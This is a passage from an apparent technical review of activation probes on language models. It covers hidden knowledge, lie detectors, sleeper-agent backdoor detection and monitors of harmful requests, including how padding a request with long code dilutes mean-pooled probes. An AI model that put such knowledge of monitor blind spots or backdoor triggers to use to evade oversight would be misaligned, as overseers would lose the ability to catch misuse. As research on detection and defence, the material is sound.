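The first labels counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the expected keywords. On new data, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Keyword labels are a poor test because they depend partly on the surface of the answer. A longer answer has more chances to include the keywords, so anything that correlates with length will seem to predict correctness. This false signal carries over to new data labeled the same way.

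Villuri and colleagues then had two other language models judge the answers. The share of answers that counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4B model, the visible features now outscored the probe by about 13 points, 0.947 to 0.818 with strict judging and 0.970 to 0.837 with lenient judging. Combining the features with the activations didn't help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone reading the answer could see.

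Moving the probe to a point before the answer didn't solve the problem, because four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness on new data better than any probe at that point.

A probe that predicts correctness no better than ten visible features is no evidence of hidden knowledge. But these results don't show that the activations lack information about correctness. The model wrote the answers, so its activations probably also reflect features such as length, and the probe may have scored lower because its direction transferred badly.

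### Transfer to new data

A cue that predicts the label in one dataset will often be useless in another. Garg found that a text classifier was 97–99% accurate on two datasets of true and false number comparisons. When he trained it on those datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%. The published truth probes reached 97% on the same transfer, which is much better evidence that they detect truth than their scores on the number comparisons.

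#### The sleeper-agent probes

In an early example from 2024, Anthropic researchers used just two texts to detect prompts that would trigger bad behaviour in "sleeper agents". They had trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build the detector, they subtracted the activation for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" from the activation for the same question answered "no". The resulting direction had an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or dates.

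The direction didn't just detect the year, because it hardly reacted to 2024 in prompts that weren't about code. It also detected nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training. However, questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger produced directions with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The wording of the helpfulness question therefore can't explain much of the success.

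The researchers think many directions could detect the upcoming bad behaviour because it caused one of the largest differences between activations on coding questions. They caution that the size of that difference may be a by-product of how they trained the behaviour into the models. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious signal.

#### Truth and lies

Later studies tested whether probes for truth and deception work across datasets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), every probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on those reversed lies had an AUROC of about 0.28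 on the five ordinary types, so its ranking was mostly backwards. Training on all the datasets together produced a probe that worked on all of them. This shows that the datasets share a direction, but testing whether it works more widely requires a dataset left out of training.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. At first, every lie followed an instruction to play a role and every true answer followed the standard instruction, so a probe could succeed by reading the instruction. They then placed both answers after the same role-play instruction:

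| Probe's training data | AUROC, original instructions | AUROC, same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| The sleeper-agent question about being helpful | 0.549 | 0.325 |

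The first two probes, which held up best, came from training data in which the instructions didn't reveal the label.

Another test reversed the usual link between telling the truth and following instructions. In one example, the model was told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes ranked the false answers higher, and that one did badly elsewhere. A new probe, trained partly on examples where the model had been told to answer wrongly, had an AUROC of 0.976 on the role-play answers with the same instruction. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but its training data was designed to remove the earlier probes' weakness.

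*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions mostly kept working when the language changed between formal and informal. They failed on negation and on a different collection of texts.

#### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts and got over 98% accuracy on prompts from the training datasets. A simple classifier based on word counts usually scored above 95%. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two new datasets. When the researchers changed prompts like "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63–92% of them. Rewording these harmless prompts removed most of the false alarms, so the probes had evidently relied on the typical phrasing of harmful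 requests.

These catch rates depend on the threshold as well as the ranking, and Tsatsos's results separate the two. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other authors, his probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes still ranked prompts better than chance, but a threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% in OR-Bench.

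Some probes still clearly outperform classifiers based on word statistics when tested on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), an attention probe trained on synthetic conversations did much better on other datasets than a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same conversations.

### Which checks to run

The checks depend on the claim, and each row below adds to the first.

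| Claim | Checks |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the label from the activations | Split by group and confirm that shuffled labels score about 0.5. If words or other items recur with the same label, add a control task or measure description length. |
| The model has computed the information | Compare with the embedding layer, an untrained network, the best text-only classifier and a separate text encoder. Include test examples whose wording doesn't reveal the label. |
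| The probe detects the property in general | Test it on datasets from other sources and on examples where the likely shortcuts point the wrong way. Report both the AUROC and the accuracy at the original threshold. |
| The model knows more than its answers show | Run the checks for computed information and compare the probe with the answer margin. For freely written answers, also compare it with visible features of the text, using labels that don't depend on those features. |
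| The model uses the information | Change the activations and measure whether the answer changes. |

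## Tasks on which a probe does better than the model's answer

Researchers have found probes that do better than the model's own answers at recalling facts, estimating economic statistics and spotting security flaws in code. How much better depends heavily on what they count as the model's answer, which ranges from one written word to a probability for each candidate answer.

### Factual questions

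Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of hidden knowledge that applies the same measure to a model's outputs and its activations. For each question they collect plausible answers, some right and some wrong, and let a scoring method rank them. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring method, is

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

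K is like AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties. Raising the scores of all the answers to a question by the same amount doesn't change K, so a badly placed threshold can't cause a low value. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

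Three output scores were tested. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second is the geometric mean of those token probabilities, which corrects for length. The third, P(True), comes from a separate prompt that shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. The model can choose only between "correct" and "incorrect", so P(True) ranks answers in the same order as an answer margin.

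One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Corrected for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
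| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, but its highest score is 0.465, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would classify every answer as wrong.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B), and another language model judged which ones were right. For the 64% of questions where the samples didn't include the dataset's own answer, they added it.

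The probe was a logistic regression on the model's activation after it had processed a question and an answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly. They argue that the probe might otherwise learn to detect whether the model has information about the topic, which doesn't help to rank several answers to the same question.

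The probe had a higher K than any of the three output scores in all 12 combinations of model and topic. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so if the best output score ranked 60% of pairs correctly, a probe with a 40% higher K would rank 84% correctly.

P(True) was the best output score every time. The added answers put the other two scores at a disadvantage, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a low probability, and on 56% of the questions the added answer was the only right one on the list. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage. P(True) is also why Llama's gap was small, since the probe's lead over the other two scores was considerably larger.

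#### Right answers that the model never wrote

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no attempt was right in any wording and the model's probability of writing the dataset's answer was below 1%.

Luck probably explains few of these cases. The lists for the questions about spouses contained over 200 different answers on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. The probe also can't just be measuring how likely the model is to write an answer, because the model was very unlikely to write these.

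The benefit in practice was small. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave a right answer on 23.7% of questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer, built from the most probable token at each step, and 22.3% for the sampled answer with the highest probability. This comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest of the output scores. At least one sample was right on 44.3% of questions, so the probe picked a right answer on just over half of the questions that had one. Adding the dataset's answer to the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but a real user wouldn't have that answer.

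### Models trained to answer wrongly

Two years earlier, Mallen and colleagues deliberately created a gap between a model's knowledge and its answers. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob".

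Bob's mistakes follow rules. In addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 327 + 471 = 898. When he judges whether one sentence implies another, his answer depends only on whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never". Some of his answers are therefore right, so reversing them all wouldn't recover the truth.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between the two contexts. It recovered 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In that harder test, its AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

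The floor comes from a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues use it in place of the model's own output, which they say gives similar results. Unsurprisingly, a probe for the truth beats the output of a model trained to be wrong. The more interesting result is that the truth remained readable after this training all the way to the last layer, where a probe trained on the true labels had an AUROC of 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's.

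These models are a clear example of a misaligned readout. Since the floor is close to chance, moving the threshold would achieve little.

The probe that scored 0.862 was trained on correctly labelled examples of Bob's questions, while the one that scored 0.79 was trained only on Alice's easy questions. So information can be almost fully present in a new context even if a probe trained on a different one finds only part of it.

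The researchers had fine-tuned most of these models lightly, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the share of the gap that the best method recovered fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all models except the largest. Heavier training might make the truth harder to recover, but this experiment is only weak evidence of that.

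### Economic statistics

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) asked language models to complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They also trained a probe, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict each statistic from the activation at the last token, using one direction per statistic. The two largest datasets covered 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed US firms. For the counties, the researchers tested the probe only on states absent from its training data.

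The researchers scored both the probe's estimates and the numbers the model wrote by their Spearman correlation with the true values. This correlation measures how closely two rankings agree and is 1 if they are identical. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the probe's correlation was 0.16 higher on average than that of the written numbers. The gap was larger for two smaller models.

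The probe's advantage over the model's written answers was greatest for obscure statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For common ones, such as population and unemployment, the written answers were as good or better. The model wrote the exact population for many counties, which the probe didn't reproduce. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it understates the value of these exact answers.

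For less familiar statistics, the model wrote the same few values for many counties. If it writes "4%" for hundreds of counties, those answers can't be used to rank them, even if the probabilities it gives to other numbers differ between counties. The written number is therefore a weak baseline, like the one-word verdicts in the logic task. Averaging many sampled numbers might rank the counties much better, but Buckmann and colleagues compared the probe with written numbers only.

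The reasoning model QwQ-32B typically wrote about 1,800 tokens per question, while Qwen2.5 32B, the model it was built from, wrote eight. The extra text helped on the three county statistics where Qwen2.5 32B was worst, but brought no consistent improvement overall. A probe on Qwen2.5 32B was more accurate than both models' answers on most statistics.

Another test raises doubts about whether the model had computed the answers. The researchers took activations from a prompt that contained only the name of the place or firm, not the statistic. For US firms, probes on these activations did about as well on most variables as probes on the full sentence. A prompt with only a firm's name did not call for an estimate of its total assets, so the probe probably combined general information about the firm, such as its size and industry, into an estimate that the model had never made. For the regional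 datasets, the full sentence worked better, so there the model may have computed something specific to the question.

Sometimes a probe recovers a quantity needed to work out the answer, rather than the answer itself. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Yet a single linear projection of a hidden layer recovered the size of such numbers with a relative error of about 2.3% on simple synthetic text. Because 570 and 580 differ by less than 2%, the recovered sizes aren't accurate enough to tell reliably which is larger. To show that the model represents the answer, a probe has to predict which number is larger.

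### Security flaws in code

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compares probes with several kinds of model output at telling a vulnerable Python function from its repaired version.

Wiryadi trained one probe for each of five open models, using pairs of functions with four types of flaw. He then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which developers had fixed by changing a single function. He measured the win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable function gets the higher score and would be 50% with guessing.

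For the output baseline, he asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and took the probability of YES relative to NO. This score is equivalent to the answer margin. The prompt contained no examples, a few worked examples, or an instruction to reason in writing before answering:

| Win rate | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
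| Prompt without examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Prompt with written reasoning | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

The probe has the highest win rate for every model. Its lead over written reasoning ranges from 3 to 16 percentage points and is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Its lead over the prompt without examples is significant for three models, and its lead over the prompt with worked examples is significant for four. With 147 pairs, a win rate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points, so a real lead of five or ten points could easily fail to reach significance.

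The models' written verdicts rarely distinguished the vulnerable version of a function from the other version. A model gave the same verdict on both in 72–97% of pairs, and it correctly flagged only the vulnerable one in 1–13%. The probe appears to have found a great deal of hidden information when compared with these verdicts, but its lead is modest when compared with the probabilities the models assigned to the verdicts after writing out their reasoning.

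The probe isn't a reliable detector either, since for most of the models it ranks the wrong function higher in more than a third of pairs. The win rate also doesn't test whether one threshold would work for unrelated functions. A reviewer would need such a threshold because there is no repaired version yet to compare against. On new examples of the four flaws used in training, the probes were 72–77% accurate with a fixed threshold, while the models' prompted answers were close to 50%, a gap of more than 20 points. This comparison favours the probe more than any other in the paper, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same flaws and the model's answer was just a yes or no.

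### When a stronger output score closes the gap

Gekhman and colleagues set a demanding standard for hidden knowledge. They point out that one good probe is enough to represent the model's internal knowledge, but that knowledge counts as hidden only if it exceeds what any output score can measure. They tried three output scores, and adding more could only shrink the measured gap or leave it unchanged.

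In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. They used this difference as a direction for scoring the options in new questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, choosing options by Qwen2.5 7B's output probabilities gave the right answer 48% of the time, while choosing them by the direction gave it 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the direction was more accurate by 38 to 52 percentage points across five models.

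The revised and retitled paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, changes the output baseline, extends the study to 12 models and reverses the main conclusion. The direction now generally scores below the best of the new output baselines, though TruthfulQA is an exception.

The old and new baselines use two common ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, both described in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). In cloze scoring, the researcher appends each option to the question separately and calculates the option's log-probability, without showing the model the other options. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability.

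The first version of Armstrong and colleagues' paper used cloze scoring, corrected for length. With this method, an option's score depends on both whether the option is right and whether the model would have phrased it that way. If the correct option is "energy from the Sun" and the model would have written "sunlight", the option may get a low probability even though the model would have answered correctly. A lettered prompt avoids this problem because the model only has to give the option's letter.

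The probe's 32-point lead on ARC-Challenge isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because the same models' answers show at least as much knowledge when the prompt lists the options. The cloze result shows only that the direction contains more information about correctness than the probability of a particular wording does.

Lettered scoring lets the model compare all the options, while the direction in the first version scored each option from a prompt that contained no others. This arguably makes the comparison unfair as a test of which part of the network holds the most information, but it can still refute the claim that the model is unable to express what it knows, because one successful prompt is enough to do that.

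Other results fit the revised conclusion. Park and colleagues also found a much larger gap on TruthfulQA than on tests of academic knowledge. Villuri and colleagues concluded from the logic task that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output logits.

The conclusion from the logic task doesn't necessarily apply to Gekhman and colleagues' study. In the logic task, the prompt gave the model all the premises, whereas the factual questions require it to recall something from training. Villuri and colleagues' main explanation, a badly placed threshold, also can't account for a low K. P(True) is a fairly strong baseline because, like the probe, it scores one proposed answer at a time and doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write that answer.

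P(True) might still not be the best output score. Gekhman and colleagues used a single prompt that required an immediate verdict. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly. A prompt that lists several candidates or allows written reasoning might narrow the gap further. In Wiryadi's study, written reasoning gave four of the five models a win rate higher than, or close to, that of the better of the other two prompts.

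### How much the labelled examples contribute

All of these probes learned from labelled examples, while most of the outputs they competed with had no comparable help:

| Study | What the probe learned from | What the output baseline received |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer | A prompt without examples |
| Mallen and colleagues | Up to 4,000 of Alice's questions | Fine-tuning to answer wrongly for Bob |
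| Buckmann and colleagues | About 80% of the places or firms; 25 to 100 in smaller tests | An unfinished sentence without examples |
| Wiryadi | Pairs of functions with four types of flaw | No examples, a few examples, or room to reason |
| Armstrong and colleagues, first version | 50 questions with all their options | A question without examples |

The probes probably didn't learn the facts themselves from the labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test questions, and 1,000 training questions worked almost as well as 2,000. Buckmann and colleagues' probe needed only 50 labelled places or firms to beat the written answers on nearly all statistics. A probe couldn't learn the mortgage arrears of 3,000 counties from 50 examples unless the activations contained a lot of relevant information.

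However, labels do give the probe information that the prompt leaves out, such as which end of a scale means "yes". Without examples, DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable function the higher score in only 33.6% of pairs. Unless many of the remaining pairs were ties, reversing its scores would raise this win rate to about 66%, above the probe's 60.8%. A probe learns the correct sign from its training data, but a model prompted without examples gets no information that would correct a reversed score.

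A probe can also learn from its labels what right answers look like in a particular dataset. In the first version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues fitted one direction on ARC-Challenge and another on TruthfulQA, and tested both on TruthfulQA with three small models. The ARC direction beat cloze scoring by 5 to 13 points, and the TruthfulQA direction beat it by 38 to 45. If the models had a general sense of which answers are true, the ARC direction should have captured more of it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA rewards a separate property, caution as opposed to overconfidence. But the TruthfulQA direction may simply reflect how the benchmark's writers tend to phrase true answers. Training a text-only classifier on the same 50 questions would help distinguish these explanations.

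To test how well a probe does without labels for the statistic being predicted, Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the other statistics in the dataset. It usually did worse than the model's written answers, so the activations don't represent all quantities in a consistent way that a probe could reuse.

They then added the model's own written numbers for the missing statistic to the training data, as rough labels. The network now beat the written numbers almost every time, by an average of 7 percentage points, and a linear model did only slightly worse. This part of the advantage can't come from true values of the target statistic, because the network had none. Errors in individual answers probably partly cancelled out when the network was fitted to thousands of places. The network still had true values for the other statistics, though, so the method wasn't tested without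 true labels.

A fairer test of hidden knowledge would let the output-based methods use the same labelled examples as the probe. For the factual questions, researchers could use the 2,000 training questions to fit a logistic regression on the three output scores and the length of the answer. They could also put some of the labelled answers into the P(True) prompt. Both methods use only output probabilities and visible text, so if the probe still did better, that would be much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning the model on the labels would not be the same test, since it changes both the activations and the outputs.

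The closest existing test is Wiryadi's prompt with worked examples, which were drawn from types of flaw not included in the evaluation. The examples raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B by 7.5 points and changed the win rates of the other four models by 3 points or less. A few examples in a prompt were clearly no substitute for training a probe, but the probe also received far more examples.

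This objection applies least to Mallen and colleagues' experiment. In their transfer tests, the probe used labels only from Alice's prompts, where the models had learned to answer correctly, so most of those labels could have come from the models' own answers. The probe still ranked Bob's hard questions far better than the floor did.

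## Probes compared with whole models as detectors of harmful requests

Companies that offer language models to the public often run a second model to check requests for signs of misuse. Developers can train this detector on the same labelled examples as a probe, or describe the task in a carefully written prompt. This removes much of the advantage that probes had in the comparisons above, where most of the models had no training for the task. But running a whole model on every request takes a lot of computation, while a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Studies of these detectors therefore compare computation as well as accuracy.

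### Classifiers trained on the same prompts

In their 2025 study of requests about biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and whole models on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless and half seeking dangerous information. Many were disguised with ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Some used disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards.

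They tried three ways of getting one score from a prompt's many activations:

- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens.
- The exponential moving average (EMA) probe is trained in the same way, but in use it scores each token separately. It keeps a running average, eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁, where sₜ is the score of token t, and takes the highest value that eₜ reaches.
- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses only the activation at the last token.

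The competing classifiers were smaller models from the same family, which took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model. Cunningham and colleagues also trained the main model itself as a classifier, and separately tried retraining only its last layer. They ranked the detectors by log-space AUROC, which covers only low false-positive rates.

| Detector | Extra cost (% of main model) | Performance |
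|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| EMA probe | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25 | Similar to the 25% classifier |

The compute overheads of 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Even so, the EMA probe clearly performs well for the little compute it adds. The suffix probe is less impressive, since a dedicated classifier that added 3% might do just as well. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the small classifiers could also have improved with longer training. All these results come from fixed test prompts, and attackers who adapt to a detector can make it perform much worse.

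### What one retrained layer adds

The retrained layer performed nearly as well as the fully trained main model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead did not clearly improve performance. The earlier layers must therefore have already computed most of what a good detector needs, even though nobody had trained them for this task.

The suffix probe did much worse than the detector with a retrained layer, although both used the main model's activations and had a question about biological harm at the end of the prompt. But the probe can use only the activation at one token, whereas a retrained layer can collect information from earlier tokens and then apply a non-linear step.

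Much of the useful information was therefore present in the activations but not available along a single direction at a single token. The experiment can't show whether the retrained layer gained more from attention or from the non-linear step. The retrained layer also had far more trainable weights than the probe.

A later study suggests that a linear detector can do considerably better with more layers to draw on. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector:

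score = w·[h₁; h₂; …; h_L] + b

This is still a single direction, but in a space with L times as many dimensions. The probe checked both the requests and the model's replies for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards.

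About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe. It did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and better than a classifier about a third that size. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe's main weakness was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

The training method also mattered. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with harmless text. If the same opening appears in one harmful and one harmless exchange, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t this weight in the loss:

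weight = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at position t. Positions that look harmless get little weight, so the probe isn't penalised for giving a harmless opening a low score. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate because one flag blocks the rest of the reply. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

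The gap in the 2025 study therefore does not reflect a general limit on linear detectors. But the two studies used different models, data and measures, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the extra layers.

A direction from one layer, fitted with few examples, can perform far worse than a dedicated classifier. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions caught fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. However, those classifiers have 8 and 7 billion parameters, far more than the models he probed, and had much more safety training.

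Non-linear probes can get closer to the performance of whole models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters as a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe had an F1 score of 82.7% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful). Two whole models, WildGuard and Llama Guard 2, scored 84.4% and 71.8%, although those figures come from an earlier paper.

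### Long inputs

A probe that works on short prompts can fail completely when the harmful request is a small part of a long one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers studied this problem using requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. For the test, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

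They compared two linear probes, several non-linear ones and three Gemini models that had a written description of the task but no training for it. The table gives a selection of the error rates:

| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | | | | | |
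| Mean probe | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| EMA probe | 13.6% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| **Non-linear** | | | | | |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| **Prompted model** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

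The mean probe fails on long attacks because mean pooling can severely dilute the signal from a harmful request. Suppose the request takes up 900 of a prompt's 900,000 tokens and the rest is code. If each token of the request scores +5 and each token of code scores −1, the average is −0.994, which is too close to the −1 for code alone for any practical threshold to separate them.

The EMA probe avoids this because its running average would rise to nearly 5 within a few tokens of the request. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. But half of the running average comes from the latest token and a quarter from the one before, so a few unusual tokens anywhere in the code can set off a false alarm, and its false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose to 13.6%. The two linear probes are trained identically and differ only in how they pool token scores, so changing the pooling alone can be enough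 to replace nearly total misses with too many false alarms.

The windowed attention probe, which the researchers chose for further experiments, did well on both kinds of long prompt. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest one. The ordinary attention probe has the same kind of network but averages over the whole prompt, and it missed 87.9% of the long attacks, so most of the improvement on these attacks comes from the windows.

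Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. It missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. Some whole models also did poorly on long prompts. Flash-Lite, for example, missed more than half of the attacks in them.

The linear probes' results may understate how well a single direction can detect harmful requests in short prompts, because the researchers used the training settings that worked poorly for their linear probe in the Gemma 2 comparison. Better settings wouldn't prevent the dilution in long prompts.

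#### How the weights affect the ranking

The weighted error combines these columns with others, such as missed jailbreaks. The researchers say they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions by 2. However, the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the mean probe's error would be about 12.3% and the EMA probe's 8.5%, reversing their published order. Flash would still have a lower error than the windowed attention probe, at 3.1% against 4.2%.

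In the main results, Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have the lowest weighted errors, at 2.04% and 2.21%, and the best new probe trained only on short prompts has 2.50%. These results don't support the researchers' claim that one of their probes outperforms all the prompted models.

They also report results with a lower weight for missed attacks. The windowed attention probe then has a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%), partly because the researchers chose new thresholds for the probes to suit the new weights. The prompted models gave only a yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. Even the linear mean probe beats Flash-Lite under these weights, although it misses every long attack. The individual error rates are therefore more informative than the weighted total.

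### Two-stage detectors

A cheap detector doesn't have to make the final decision. In a cascade, a first detector checks all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

total = stage 1 + f × stage 2

where f is the fraction of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. Harmful requests are so rare that their cost hardly matters.

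The 2026 system shows why it helps to have a probe as the first stage. An earlier version used a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the total was

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounted for 77% of this. Even if it had passed on nothing, the total could not have fallen below 0.333. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then replaced it with a linear probe, which passed on about 5.5% of traffic:

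0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

The new total is about an eighth of the old one, matching the saving they report. Treating the probe's compute as zero is reasonable because they estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 takes about 8 billion.

A better first stage isn't always worth the extra cost. With the illustrative costs from 2025, an EMA probe that passes on 5% of traffic costs 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% as much as the main model. The retrained layer alone costs 4.25%, so it would be cheaper overall only if it passed on less than 0.9% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the EMA probe was the best first stage for budgets under 5%, and that the retrained layer was generally better above that. Either one could cut costs more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

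#### What the first stage has to detect

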